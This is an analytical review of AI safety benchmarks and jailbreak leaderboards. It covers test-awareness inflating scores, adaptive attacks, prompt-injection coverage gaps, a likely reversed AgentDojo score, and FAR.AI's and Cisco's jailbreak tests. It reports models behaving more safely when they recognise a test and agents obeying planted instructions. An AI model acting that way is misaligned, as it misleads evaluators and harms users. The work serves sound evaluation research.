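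A benchmark can understate how often a model behaves unsafely if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 60 per cent of test cases as tests. It behaves unsafely in 1 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of the rest, which it takes for real use. Its unsafe rate on the benchmark will be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10, or 4.6 per cent. In similar real cases, the rate will be 10 per cent if the model never mistakes real use for a test.

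This evidence applies less clearly to ordinary refusals. If a chatbot refuses to write a fraudulent letter for the same reason in a test and in use, its score will be accurate even if it can detect the test. The risk of a misleading score is greatest when a model has learned that testers punish a behaviour that otherwise helps it complete tasks.

Testers can make cases harder to recognise as tests by basing them on real conversations, which Yu and colleagues also recommend for other reasons. They can also compare runs in which a model's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This comparison is useful but imperfect, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the cases it recognises may differ from the rest in other ways.

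### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The tester fixes a static attack in advance, while an adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the system. The distinction matters most when evaluating a defence, since known attacks are easy to block.

Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most had kept attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

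In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences against evasion attacks. The designers of those defences had tried to test them adaptively, but their attacks were too weak. Calling a test "adaptive" therefore doesn't guarantee that it is hard.

A low success rate can be misleading when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that resists one version of a request will often resist similar ones. However, real attackers also learn from their failures.

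Static tests are still worth running because they are cheap and their results are easy to compare. Adaptive test results are harder to compare because they depend on the attackers' skill, time and money. If one team breaks a chatbot in a day and another team fails to break a rival chatbot in a week, the second chatbot may be stronger or the second team may be weaker. A useful adaptive result therefore includes the number of attempts and how much the attackers knew about the system.

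Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as a lower bound on risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design bridges to carry more than the expected load. This makes sense for estimating how often a determined attacker will succeed, because the attacker can use the benchmark's attacks and many others. It doesn't work for estimating how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. Only about 1 per cent of the interactions in WildChat contained well-known jailbreak patterns, so a chatbot that fails 30 per cent of jailbreak tests may fail far less often with its real users.

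### Checking scores against incidents

The most direct test of a safety benchmark would be whether chatbots with better scores cause fewer harmful incidents. No published study seems to have tested this across a range of deployed chatbots. Yu and colleagues found few benchmarks that link their scores to any outside measure. Their notable exception is MEDFAIR, a benchmark of fairness in medical AI, but it uses established measures of clinical performance rather than reports of harm to patients. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2 per cent included a comparison with a more realistic setting, though such a comparison does not show what happened in actual use.

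A researcher could do such a study by recording several chatbots' scores before release and then having people judge a random sample of real conversations with each one. The sample would have to be large. In Yu and colleagues' example, the corrected rate for violence is 120 answered requests per 100,000, so finding 100 such answers would mean reviewing about 83,000 requests for a single chatbot. An automatic judge could do most of the reading, but its false alarms could easily outnumber the real cases.

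Public incident reports are easier to obtain than private conversations, but they rarely include how many people used the system without trouble. A popular chatbot will probably have more reported incidents than an obscure one, even if the popular one is safer. Victims of fraud may also never find out that the fraudster used a chatbot, or which one.

Companies also act on bad results. If a chatbot scores badly on fraud and its developer adds a filter before release, few incidents may follow. The benchmark will then seem to have predicted poorly, even though it helped prevent the harm. A fair study would need to test the exact system the public uses, including its filters, and retest it whenever the developer changes it.

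## Why benchmarks cover different attacks and rank models differently

One AI model may do better on HarmBench and another on AgentDojo. Both results can be correct, because HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and AgentDojo tests whether an agent ignores instructions planted in its data. But rankings can also differ because the benchmarks count successes differently or because someone made a scoring mistake, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

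### Which attacks the benchmarks cover

Iyer and colleagues used their grid, which sorts attacks by target and technique, to check what the benchmarks HarmBench, AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover. InjecAgent is a 2024 benchmark by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues with 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection against agents. Iyer's team placed most attack methods in the grid by finding the matching leaf in their taxonomy and looking up its cell. The attacks in AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the two agent benchmarks, have no leaves of their own, so the team placed them by the attacker's goal and the attack's route. A cell counts as fully covered if a benchmark has at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partly covered if it has fewer methods and no dedicated set.

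| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety bypass | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | None | None |
| System and tool hijacking | None | None | None | None | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | None |
| Information exfiltration | None | None | None | None | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | None |
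| Service disruption | None | None | None | None | None | None |

The three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. When Iyer and colleagues added AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, the total stayed at six because all three test jailbreaks that HarmBench already covers.

The two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover exactly the same two cells. HarmBench shares no cells with either, so Iyer and colleagues are only partly right that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. The overlap between the agent benchmarks is useful because a tester can check one benchmark's results against another's only where both test the same thing.

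The audit's most important finding is that none of the six benchmarks covers service disruption. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack called OverThink, which made models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) while still answering correctly. A judge that looks for harmful content would pass all of those answers. Another attack, ThinkTrap, cut a service to 1 per cent of its normal capacity with only five requests a minute. To detect such attacks, a benchmark would have to record the length, delay and cost of each response, which none of the six does.

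"No benchmark" here means none of these six. SafeRAG, a 2025 benchmark for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, includes a denial-of-service attack. AgentDojo suggests that the number of user tasks an agent completes under attack can be read as a measure of its resistance to denial of service. But its attackers mostly want the agent to do something else, such as send money, so the measure doesn't show how the agent would cope with an attack designed to waste its time.

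The column for model internals, which would include attacks that change a model's internal signals while it produces a response, is also empty. On the same set of harmful requests, one such attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for GCG. Many of these attacks require access to the model's parameters, so the empty column matters more to a company that publishes its parameters than to one that offers only a chat window.

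### Whether 25 per cent is the right figure

Measuring coverage by counting cells gives every cell equal weight, although the cell for safety bypass by obfuscation has 125 leaves and five cells have none. The covered cells hold 409 of the 507 leaves, so weighting each cell by its number of leaves raises coverage from 25 to about 81 per cent.

Iyer and colleagues reply that the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have studied an attack, and that service disruption has few leaves because few people have worked on it. This is a fair objection to weighting by leaves, but it doesn't justify equal weights, because nobody has shown that the 24 cells are equally dangerous either.

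The higher figure has a worse problem. It counts every leaf in a covered cell as tested. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 leaves, but its 18 attack methods can have tested only a small share of them. The 81 per cent figure also depends heavily on the partly covered cells and falls to 55 per cent without them.

A bank could choose better weights than either of these by estimating how often each kind of attack will happen and how much damage it would do. If its chatbot can only answer questions, the bank might give the hijacking row almost no weight. Without such estimates, the list of empty cells is more useful than any percentage.

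The list also has to be updated as research changes. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, safety bypass fell from 92 to 74 per cent of the distinct attacks in Iyer and colleagues' papers, while hijacking rose from 5 to 16 per cent. They suggest that the gap in coverage may be widening because no benchmark covers the growing categories. Their table partly contradicts this, because both agent benchmarks cover hijacking by indirect injection, which accounts for 45 of the 68 hijacking leaves.

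### Six ways in which agent benchmarks differ

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave and classified each on six axes that describe how it tests safety. They then ran models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the rankings agreed.

The four benchmarks are AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. AgentHarm gives an agent openly harmful tasks, such as committing fraud, and measures whether it carries them out. ODCV-Bench gives an agent a performance target that it can reach by breaking a rule or an ethical norm, and measures how often the agent breaks one.

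| Axis | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of pressure | The user's request | Planted instructions | Planted instructions | A performance target |
| Environment | Isolated, with artificial tools | Software container | Isolated | Software container |
| Agent's powers | Fixed set of tools | Fixed set of tools | Fixed set of tools | Can run its own commands |
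| Judge | Rubric written by people | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Panel of models |
| What the judge looks for | A completed harmful task | A forbidden action | A forbidden action | A pattern across scenarios |
| Usefulness | Not measured | Reported separately | Not measured | Reported separately |

The axes help explain why a model can score differently on different benchmarks. An agent trained to refuse criminal requests hasn't necessarily learned to distrust instructions in an email, so its results may change with the source of the attack. The agent's abilities also matter, because being unable to run commands limits the damage it can do.

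Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use isolated environments, 26 give the agent a fixed set of tools, and 24 measure safety but not usefulness. Only six test an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. None is mainly about whether an agent behaves consistently when a tester rewords the same task.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Li and colleagues put AgentDojo among the benchmarks that run in software containers, but its original environments are simulated with ordinary program objects. A later extension added tasks that need a container, but Li and colleagues left those out when they ran their models.

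### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested 12 models, using 50 cases per model for AgentHarm and InjecAgent and 250 for AgentDojo. For ODCV-Bench, they used its developers' published results. The table shows six of the 12 models, and higher scores are worse.

| Unsafe results | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
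| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok did worst on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but best on AgentDojo, where GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini failed every case. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark produces "contradictory safety conclusions".

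They support this with Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree. To calculate it, a researcher adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks. If the benchmarks agree, some models get low totals and others get high ones. If they disagree, the totals are close together. With m benchmarks and n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. If two benchmarks put three models in the same order, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, S is 8 and W is 1. If they put the models in opposite orders, every total is 4 and W is 0.

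Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 for the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks, with a p-value of 0.94, so random rankings would agree at least this well 94 per cent of the time. They accurately describe this as no evidence of agreement, but they also make the stronger claim that the rankings are "essentially unrelated". With 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 before the p-value falls below 0.05, so the test could easily miss a modest real agreement.

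W also has a simple relation to the average correlation between pairs of rankings (when there are no ties):

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

Four unrelated rankings should have an average correlation of about zero, which corresponds to a W of 0.25. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2, so these benchmarks agreed less than unrelated ones usually would. The difference could be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if one of the four rankings were reversed.

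Applying the formula to the published scores gives a W of 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for tied ranks. Neither quite matches the reported figure, possibly because Li and colleagues handled ties differently. All three values are below 0.25.

### What the disagreement can show

The four benchmarks can disagree without contradicting each other because they measure different risks. An agent can reliably refuse to commit fraud and still obey instructions in a planted email. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with safety having separate dimensions. If so, a buyer needs several scores, and the disagreement may not come from flaws in the benchmarks.

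InjecAgent adds almost nothing to the comparison. Ten of the 11 models that count towards W had no failures and Grok had one in 50 cases, so InjecAgent's ranking of these models depends on a single response. A model with no failures in 50 cases could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7 per cent. The ties also lower W. Even if the other three benchmarks had ranked all 11 models identically, with Grok last, the uncorrected W would have been only 0.67.

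Li and colleagues switched to InjecAgent's harder setting because most models almost never failed in the ordinary one. They took the first 25 cases from each of its two parts. A random sample would have been better, since neighbouring cases in a test set often resemble each other.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the only two of the four that test the same risk, so a disagreement between them is harder to explain. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every planted instruction in InjecAgent and, according to the table, followed every one in AgentDojo. A complete reversal in three models from three companies suggests a scoring problem, although the benchmarks also differ in their details.

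### Whether the AgentDojo scores are reversed

Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate on AgentDojo as 1 minus "security". This is correct if "security" means the share of attacks that failed. If it means the share that succeeded, the calculation reverses the ranking, and models that resist more attacks appear more vulnerable.

In AgentDojo's original design, "security" refers to the attacker's success. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a "security function" that checks whether the agent has met the attacker's goal, and Invariant Labs, a company that helped develop AgentDojo, explains security the same way. Under this convention, 1 minus security is the share of attacks that failed.

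Li and colleagues seem to have used a different version of the software, however. They mention a set of tasks called "workspace plus" and an option to leave out sandbox tasks, both of which belong to the version of Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. That version's documentation defines security as whether the agent "avoided executing the attacker's malicious goal", followed by "targeted attack success rate" in brackets. Those are opposites, so the documentation doesn't settle the question.

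The scores appear to be reversed. In Inspect's 2025 results, the standard attack succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6. To score 100 per cent, Opus 4.6 would have to have carried out the attacker's task in all 250 cases, even though some of AgentDojo's original attacker's tasks take up to 20 steps and agents often fail at long tasks even when they try. If the scores were reversed, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini would have no failures, as on InjecAgent, and Grok would have the highest failure rate (60 per cent), as it does on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench.

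One model, Llama 4 Maverick, fits this explanation badly. It failed 42 per cent of InjecAgent's cases, the most of any model, but its AgentDojo score would be only 8 per cent if reversed. It may have been unable to complete many of AgentDojo's longer tasks, or the published score of 92 per cent may be correct.

Li and colleagues considered whether the perfect failure rates might be an artefact. They attribute the rates to highly capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones, and point out that AgentDojo's different environments ranked the models in similar orders. But this check can't detect a reversed score, because the score would be reversed in every environment and the orders would still agree.

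A reversal would change the study's main result, raising W from 0.15 to 0.45, or from 0.19 to 0.56 with the correction for ties. The strongest correlation in the study, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become +0.53. But the evidence for agreement would still be weak, because much of it would come from Grok ranking last on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, the remaining models all tie on InjecAgent, so it drops out. The other three benchmarks give a corrected W of 0.48 (p-value about 0.17), compared with 0.33 expected by chance.

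The published evidence makes a reversal likely but doesn't prove it. Anyone with the study's records could settle this by checking whether the agent did what the attacker wanted in one AgentDojo case. Until someone does, the AgentDojo column and the W of 0.10 are poor evidence that safety benchmarks contradict each other.

### One name for several measurements

Twelve of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue use the attack success rate or a close variant as their main metric. Others report a harm score, a safety score, an unsafe rate or a misalignment rate. When metrics share a name, readers can more easily miss that the numbers may not be comparable. In Solanke's AISafetyBenchExplorer, the catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, labels such as "accuracy" and "safety score" can likewise refer to different judges, scoring rules and threat models.

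GPT-4o's results on AgentDojo show how much the software used to run a benchmark can matter. On the original leaderboard, an attack that claims to be an important message succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time. In the Inspect version, the attack of the same name succeeded 31.4 per cent of the time against the same dated release of the model. GPT-4o completed about the same share of ordinary tasks in both versions, at 69.1 and 68.8 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack success rate rose slightly, from 7.3 to 8.5 per cent. The attack succeeded less often against Claude in both versions, but the gap between the two models fell from 40 percentage points to 23.

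Inspect runs the agent and its tools in its own way, which may explain part of the difference. The test cases have also changed, with 14 attacker's tasks in the workspace environment instead of the original six. This raises the workspace share of all cases from 38 per cent to 59 per cent, leaving out workspace plus. If planted instructions work less often in the workspace than in the other environments, this change alone would lower the overall rate. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a separate modified version, also fixed errors in the original tasks. "AgentDojo" without a version number could mean any of these tests.

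Models can also receive different instructions. In the original AgentDojo study, Debenedetti and colleagues gave some Claude models an extra prompt that Anthropic recommended, and gave Llama 3 a prompt explaining how to use tools. This is reasonable for comparing each model at its best, but a developer who wants to know how the models behave with one fixed prompt needs a different test.

Rates can also have different denominators. Li and colleagues compare ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the agent's tools, with OpenAgentSafety, in which the agent uses real tools. They give a failure rate of 23.9 per cent for ToolEmu and 50 to 86 per cent for OpenAgentSafety, and conclude that realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. The ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent tested, while the OpenAgentSafety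 range covers several agents and only tasks in which safety was at risk.

### Repeated attempts

If a tester counts a goal as achieved when any attempt succeeds, the number of attempts can change the attack success rate more than any of these differences. An attack with an independent 2 per cent chance of success per attempt has an expected rate of about 64 per cent after 50 attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If a paper compared that rate with 30 per cent for a second attack tried once per goal, the first attack would look about twice as strong, although the second would almost certainly do better if both had 50 attempts.

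Attempts often differ in their chance of success. Suppose half of the goals have a 4 per cent chance per attempt and the other half are impossible. The average is still 2 per cent, but after 50 attempts the expected share of goals achieved is only 43.5 per cent, because the impossible ones fail every time. A tester therefore can't calculate the result for 50 attempts from the average result for one.

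CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, ran two sets of attacks on AgentDojo: the benchmark's own and stronger ones that CAISI developed with the UK AI Security Institute. When it repeated the new attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. Some of the attacker's tasks must have been much harder than others, because if every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, three attempts would have been enough to reach 92 per cent.

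AgentDojo also lets testers count a case as a success if any of several attacks works. Adding attacks can raise the success rate but can't lower it, so a result for five attacks isn't comparable with a result for one.

The relevant attack success rate depends on how the system is used. A bank can lock an account after three suspicious messages, so it might want the success rate for three attempts. A company that publishes its model's parameters can't limit attempts, so it should report how the rate grows as attackers keep trying.

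### Conditions for a fair comparison

Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* that attack success rates often don't support researchers' conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. The rates may measure different things, or measure the intended thing badly.

The conditions a tester should keep the same depend on the question. To compare two models, the tester should use the same goals, number of attempts and judge. For adaptive attacks, the wording may differ between models, but the attackers need equal time, money and access. To compare two attacks, the tester should keep the model, its instructions and its filters the same. To test whether an update made a chatbot safer, the tester should run the old and new versions on the same release of the benchmark.

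Using the same judge for every model can still favour one of them. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge all the AgentHarm responses, including GPT-5.4's own, and acknowledge that this could bias its score. ODCV-Bench handles this problem better by using four judges and excluding each judge's verdicts on models from its own family.

Running two models on the same cases also makes it easier to detect a difference between them. Suppose one model fails 35 of 200 cases and another fails 24. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, about 13 to 23 per cent and 8 to 17 per cent, overlap, so the totals alone leave the order in doubt. Suppose also that both models failed the same 20 cases, while 15 cases were failed only by the first and 4 only by the second. The shared failures don't help show which model is safer, so the comparison depends on the other 19. If the models were equally safe, a split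 at least as uneven as 15 to 4 would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. Readers can't do this calculation if the tester publishes only the two totals.

To control for capability, Li and colleagues recommend comparing agents that complete a similar share of ordinary tasks. Averaging success rates across attacks can also be misleading. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing a security code. An agent could have a high attack success rate because it often sends harmless messages for attackers, even if it rarely gives away anything important.

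### What testers should report

Basic information is often missing. Of the 45 entries in Li and colleagues' catalogue (the 40 benchmarks and five related resources), 26 leave out the number of tasks or the number of tools. Li and colleagues propose that every new agent benchmark should report at least:

- the threat model and what the agent has permission to do
- how realistic the environment is
- a measure that combines safety and usefulness
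- how often the agent refuses harmless tasks
- harm weighted by severity
- how much results vary between runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals
- how the developers checked any model used as a judge
- how the scores correlate with models' general capability.

All eight items would help a reader, though a combined measure of safety and usefulness should be reported with its separate parts. The list leaves out several things that can change a ranking, including the number of attempts, the exact model version, and the testing software version. It also leaves out whether a higher score is better or worse, so a researcher could report all eight items and still present AgentDojo results in the wrong direction.

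Small ambiguities in a scoring rule also matter. For ODCV-Bench, Li and colleagues count a run as misaligned if its severity is above 3 in their text, but 3 or more in the note under their table. A run with a severity of exactly 3 would therefore count as misaligned only under the second rule.

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations divides the work into three stages. Evaluators define what they want to find out and choose a suitable benchmark, then set up and run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results. This order makes sense because good reporting can't make up for testing the wrong thing. If a hospital wants to know whether an assistant will obey instructions hidden in patients' emails, a complete report of the assistant's AgentHarm score won't answer the question.

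Li and colleagues also suggest that researchers agree on a shared set of eight to ten benchmarks covering all the main risks. This would make models much easier to compare, but it would give developers a small, known target to train for, and attacks outside the set might get even less attention than they do now. Keeping some cases hidden and replacing them regularly would make the benchmarks harder to train for. To draw attention to the attacks that the shared set doesn't test, the organisers could mark them on a published map like Iyer and colleagues' grid.

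The easiest improvement would be to publish the result of every case and a few complete transcripts. Other researchers could then recalculate the rate for a different number of attempts, compare two models case by case, or leave out tasks that the weaker model can't do. Developers who need to keep their prompts secret could publish the verdicts under case numbers and show the transcripts only to auditors. In Li and colleagues' study, a single AgentDojo transcript published with its score would show whether 100 per cent meant Claude had obeyed every attacker or none.

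## How industry and academic benchmarks differ

University researchers and companies may be interested in the same kind of attack but need different benchmarks. A researcher who has invented a jailbreak wants a test that other researchers can repeat to check whether the jailbreak works better than older ones. A company about to release a chatbot wants to know whether its filters will stop its own users from jailbreaking it.

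University groups made StrongREJECT and much of AgentDojo. MLCommons, an industry consortium, presents its jailbreak benchmark as a common standard. Companies that make benchmarks include model developers such as OpenAI and security vendors such as Cisco. Independent makers include nonprofits such as FAR.AI and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The table shows what each kind of maker usually does.

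| | University groups | Consortia | Companies | Independent evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Compare attacks and defences | Give developers and buyers a common grade | Find faults before release, or compare models for customers | Show governments and the public which safeguards hold |
| Usual attacker | Varies, up to one who knows the model's parameters | A user who sends one message | A user, often in a long conversation | A user who combines known techniques |
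| Access | Public interface or public parameters | Public interface | Full for their own models, public interface for others | Public interface, sometimes more by agreement |
| Test cases | Mostly public | Part public, part hidden | Mostly private | Often partly withheld |
| Names of tested models | Published | Sometimes withheld | Published | Usually published |
| Upkeep | Often little after publication | Numbered versions | Frequent | Varies |
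| Who can repeat the test | Anyone with access to the same models | Only the consortium, for the hidden part | Mostly the company itself | The evaluator and people it approves |

There are many exceptions. Invariant Labs, a company, helped develop AgentDojo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, also tests models for developers before release.

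Outsiders often have trouble testing closed models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, and that nondisclosure agreements can stop testers from publishing what they find. A university group can avoid these problems by testing models with public parameters, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but its results may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

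### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four companies' flagship models. FAR.AI's software can combine 67 techniques in more than 100 million ways. All the attacks are static, and even the follow-up messages that some of them include are fixed in advance.

The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Trying all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three stages:

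1. Each attack faces eight requests per subject and has to succeed on at least four.
2. Attacks that pass face 24 new requests in that subject and have to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks face all 72 requests in the subject. An attack that succeeds on at least 75 per cent counts as a universal jailbreak.

The first stage loses few good attacks. An attack that works on 75 per cent of requests has about a 3 per cent chance of failing on five or more of the eight.

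| Model | Found by random search (1,000 attacks) | Found with expert guidance (500 attacks) | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A policymaker may find a price easier to understand than an attack success rate. But the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, which would have been higher for the same models if the team had tried twice as many attacks and still found nothing.

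The count of universal jailbreaks depends heavily on the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini checks whether each response complies, addresses the request, and contains enough of the harmful details that the team listed in advance. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, it missed 23.6 per cent of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of failures. This makes the 75 per cent threshold much stricter than it looks. If those error rates applied to every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98 per cent to qualify:

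0.98 × 0.764 + 0.02 × 0.023 ≈ 0.75

In biology the judge missed 33 per cent of successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67 per cent. The error rate must vary between attacks, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The judge may be more accurate when a response is blatantly harmful. Still, its misses make Grok 4.5's result of no universal jailbreaks in biology weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

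Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors don't affect the comparison between models. This is reasonable for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, since the judge missed similar shares of their successful jailbreaks. It is less clear for OpenAI's models, because the judge missed all five of the successful jailbreaks that people found among 100 GPT-5.5 responses in the first round of labelling. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and a model that fails 5 per cent of the time is still far from the 75 per cent threshold. The ranking is therefore probably right, though a model with no universal jailbreaks can still be jailbroken.

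The published error rates may also be slightly too low. The five people who labelled the responses all worked for FAR.AI. The team reviewed the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, which raised agreement from 86 to 89 per cent. It didn't review the responses on which the two agreed, though both could have been wrong.

FAR.AI withholds details that could help attackers, but governments, AI safety institutes, model developers and established security researchers can ask for the full report. The companies saw it before publication. This approach is more open than most private testing, but a student without a track record would probably struggle to repeat the work.

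FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, in which it asks developers to protect models against known techniques and combinations that attackers can easily find. Passing doesn't certify that a model is secure. There is demand for a common standard, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also describes the lack of an agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute, a state evaluator, proposes principles for testing defences against misuse.

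### Cisco's test of 15 models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models for Cisco. Each model received 2,006 single-message attacks and an average of about 466 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows seven of the models. The single-message figures for the two Nova models are calculated from the published differences.

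| Attack success rate | Single message | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Conley and Chang conclude that a model's single-message score doesn't reliably predict how it will do in a conversation. Their figures support this useful warning about benchmarks such as AILuminate, which test one message at a time. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Nova Lite's attack success rate was 35 points lower in conversations, yet a conversation shouldn't make the same harmful goal harder to achieve, because an attacker with several messages can always begin with the best single-message attack.

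The two tests must therefore differ in other ways. Their content may differ, since the report highlights hate speech and profanity in the single-message test and murder and prompt extraction in the conversations. The counting may also differ. Conversations average about 4.8 attacks, and Cisco counts each attack separately, so a conversation in which the fifth attack works could add four failed attacks and one successful one.

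This way of counting also probably makes Cisco's confidence intervals too narrow, because they treat every attack as independent. The average model had only about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation are probably related.

Outsiders can't easily check the verdicts either. Conley and Chang took them from Cisco's existing records without judging the responses again, and they don't report how often raters agreed. The prompt bank was also deliberately built to include attacks with high success rates, so a 25 per cent score doesn't mean a model would fail in a quarter of real attacks.

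The comparison of the two Grok settings is more convincing because the model and the test were the same. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, roughly halved the attack success rate in conversations. A buyer could therefore learn very little from a score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" that doesn't specify the setting.

FAR.AI and Cisco both found models from Google and xAI much easier to jailbreak than those from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used different model versions, prompts and judges, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. That agreement doesn't cover Amazon's models, which FAR.AI didn't test.

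Companies often update their leaderboards faster than academics update their benchmarks, but a change in a score can be hard to interpret. In one monthly edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), the security score of Alibaba's largest listed Qwen3.5 model fell from 92.37 to 77.58, and GPT-5.4 Nano's fell from 91.49 to 74.73. That Qwen model's parameters are public and don't change within a release, so its score most likely fell because F5 changed its attacks or how it ran the test, not because the model became less safe.

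Companies also choose what their rankings reward. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard ranks models by how much potentially harmful content they produce, which favors models that refuse more, but it also shows each model's over-refusal score in brackets.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its filters for the other's tests, so the results apply to the models rather than the finished products.

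OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better on most of their tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with serious misuse, including drug production and planning attacks. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that the other's models had outperformed their own on some tests. Such findings are more credible than a company's praise for its own product, though neither company treated the results as an exact comparison.

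In-house tools tend to suit the models they were made for. Anthropic's main setup required models to request tools in a text format it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6 per cent of transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, which a developer can do with its own models.

OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions had a different bias, because its testers found the attacks by probing particular OpenAI models and then replayed the same messages to Claude. These attacks might miss weaknesses that only Claude had, so Claude's good result is weaker evidence of its security than the same score on attacks developed against Claude would be.

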